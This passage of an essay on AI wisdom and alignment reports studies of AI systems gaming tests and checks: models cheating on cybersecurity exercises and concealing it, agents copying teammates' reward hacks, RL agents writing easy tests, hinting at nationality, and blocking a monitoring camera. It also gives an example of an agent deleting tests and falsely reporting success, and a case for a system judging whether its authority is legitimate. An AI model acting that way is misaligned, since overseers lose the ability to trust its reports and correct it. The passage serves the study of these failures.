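| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough (the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), so small differences near the top of the table mean little. The difference between top and bottom is far too large for this imprecision to explain. Capable systems evidently need not exploit every gap in their instructions, but some still exploit such gaps more often than not.

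Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates at which five models cheated, unprompted, on cybersecurity exercises where the task was to find hidden strings of text by a permitted route. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs.

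Other agents' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When the agents learned that work would count as long as it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated, although such agents rarely did so alone. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had previously seen a successful cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record.

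These agents did not behave well consistently, as an agent with practical wisdom would. A low rate of cheating by an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a group. These tests also do not compare longer horizons with shorter ones, so they cannot show whether foresight makes cheating more likely.

### Machines that are unsure of their objective

One remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. It then has a reason to ask before acting, just as the daughter had a reason to take unpaid leave before deciding about the post. If the care robot estimated some chance that the father would object, it could do better by checking with him before taking over the cooking.

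*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) surveys work on learning objectives from people's comparisons and on choosing which questions to ask them. It also covers proposals to limit how strongly a machine optimises, which would stop the recommender system before its gains turned into losses.

Uncertainty solves the problem only if the robot's list of possible objectives includes the right one. If the list omits the father's wish to run his own kitchen, his answers may make the robot confident of something false. He might also say yes out of politeness, or because the robot has talked him into it. Edward Chang also objects that a machine that learns what someone prefers has not assessed whether the preference is wise.

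### A short-sighted machine with a far-sighted judge

Since a longer horizon can reward manipulation, designers might shorten it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a machine to maximise only the reward for its next action. To stop the machine from being reckless, a judge adds to that reward an estimate of how useful the action will be later. In the Bellman equation, the judge's estimate replaces the discounted value of the next state. The robot that could flatter the father now gains nothing from his later ratings, so it would flatter him only if the judge approved.

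They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs passed. With MONA, it got lower scores in training but did better on good tests that it had not seen.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. With MONA, it did about as well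 as anyone could without using nationality.
- In a simple grid world, a program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. With a longer horizon, the program learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. The MONA version did not.

These results count directly against the idea that a longer horizon makes an optimiser wiser. But they depend on keeping the judge's opinion separate from what actually happens. When the researchers based approval on simulated results, the hinting about nationality returned.

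The method does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It would also discourage good strategies that the judge cannot understand. AlphaGo, for example, once made a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and a judge would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, not for present ones. MONA still relies on long-term judgment, but it leaves that judgment to the overseer, so an overseer with poor judgment would train the machine to act badly.

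### Norms, reasons and character

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that machines should follow standards suited to their social role rather than try to maximise anyone's preferences. The people affected would have to agree on these standards. A good nurse, for example, tells her patient the truth and asks before she rearranges his kitchen, rather than trying to maximise his ratings of her. A robot that kept to such standards would not flatter the father, whatever its discount factor. But standards can conflict, and McDowell's question about who recognises the exceptions applies to machines too.

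Explaining the reasons behind standards might help a model handle new cases. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly gives reasons for acting in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some cases where the stakes are especially high. A model that understood the reasons could tell when to make an exception.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested such training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. This is some evidence that training on reasons generalises to new situations better than training on verdicts. It does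 not show that the model understands the reasons, since the two people on the beach also behaved alike.

Anthropic does not yet treat its models as wise. In its constitution, it generally asks Claude to put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of its other ethical aims when they conflict, because Claude's values might be flawed without anyone knowing.

Designers could aim at virtues, such as honesty and patience, instead of an objective. Chang calls virtue indispensable as an inspiration but says designers cannot install, measure or audit it in a running system. The training with stories suggests that he is too pessimistic about installing something like good character. His case about measurement is stronger, because Vaid's agents would have looked honest to anyone who tested each one only in isolation.

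### A layer that questions the objective

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang proposes a separate layer that decides whether a machine should optimise an objective at all. Before the machine acts, the layer has to settle three things explicitly:

- the temporal horizon, or how far into the future consequences count
- the relational boundary, or whose gains and losses count
- irreversibility, or which losses nobody could undo or make up for

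A long horizon is only one of his three commitments. He rejects long-horizon prediction as a definition of wisdom because it ignores permanent losses and the people affected.

He describes a programming agent told to clean up a repository, a shared store of code. The agent deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. His layer would first check whether the objective accounted for next year's repairs and the colleagues who relied on the tests, and whether anyone could restore the tests. It could then revise the objective, take a step that is easy to reverse, refer the matter to a person, or refuse. It would also keep six assessments separate instead of combining them in one score, so that a long-term gain could not automatically outweigh harm to people the objective left out.

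Chang uses the paperclip example and Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the intelligence-completeness thesis, on which all this is only more intelligence. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The repository case supports him up to a point, because it shows that intelligence alone does not guarantee wisdom. More intelligence will lead the agent to keep the tests if its objective is the project's health over five years, but to delete them more thoroughly if its objective is to have as few files as possible.

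It does not follow that wisdom needs a separate layer. The agent with the five-year objective acted well without one, and so would an agent that was unsure what "clean up" meant and asked. Chang also points out that flattery, false statements and unsafe tool use have persisted while models have become far more capable. The cheating rates support part of this, because some very capable models still cheat often. But Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, and better training could explain the drop without a new layer.

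Part of the proposal even fits the optimisation model. One component takes the original objective, adjusts it for the three commitments and passes a new objective to the optimiser:

U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

Here U is the original objective, T is the adjustment, and H, R and I stand for the horizon, the relational boundary and irreversibility. The optimiser then maximises U′. Someone who thinks wisdom is optimisation with the right objective could accept this and treat the layer's refusals as limits on the options. She would disagree with Chang about where the right objective and limits come from.

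Chang answers that people supply them. Human authorities can change the layer's rules and thresholds through a channel for revising values, which also protects some rules from changes made under pressure, much as Ulysses protected his plan from the Sirens. The paper leaves formulas for the six assessments, and any tests, to later work.

It does contain a hard case for the layer, in which an employee discovers that her institution is defrauding the public, but the official rules forbid her to report it. Chang says a wise system should then assess whether the authority is legitimate, and he suggests checking for proper authorisation, real accountability and signs that wrongdoers have taken control. He accepts that these checks will not settle every case. A machine could confirm from the records that an oversight committee met every month, but it would still have to judge whether anyone on the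 committee was free to object.
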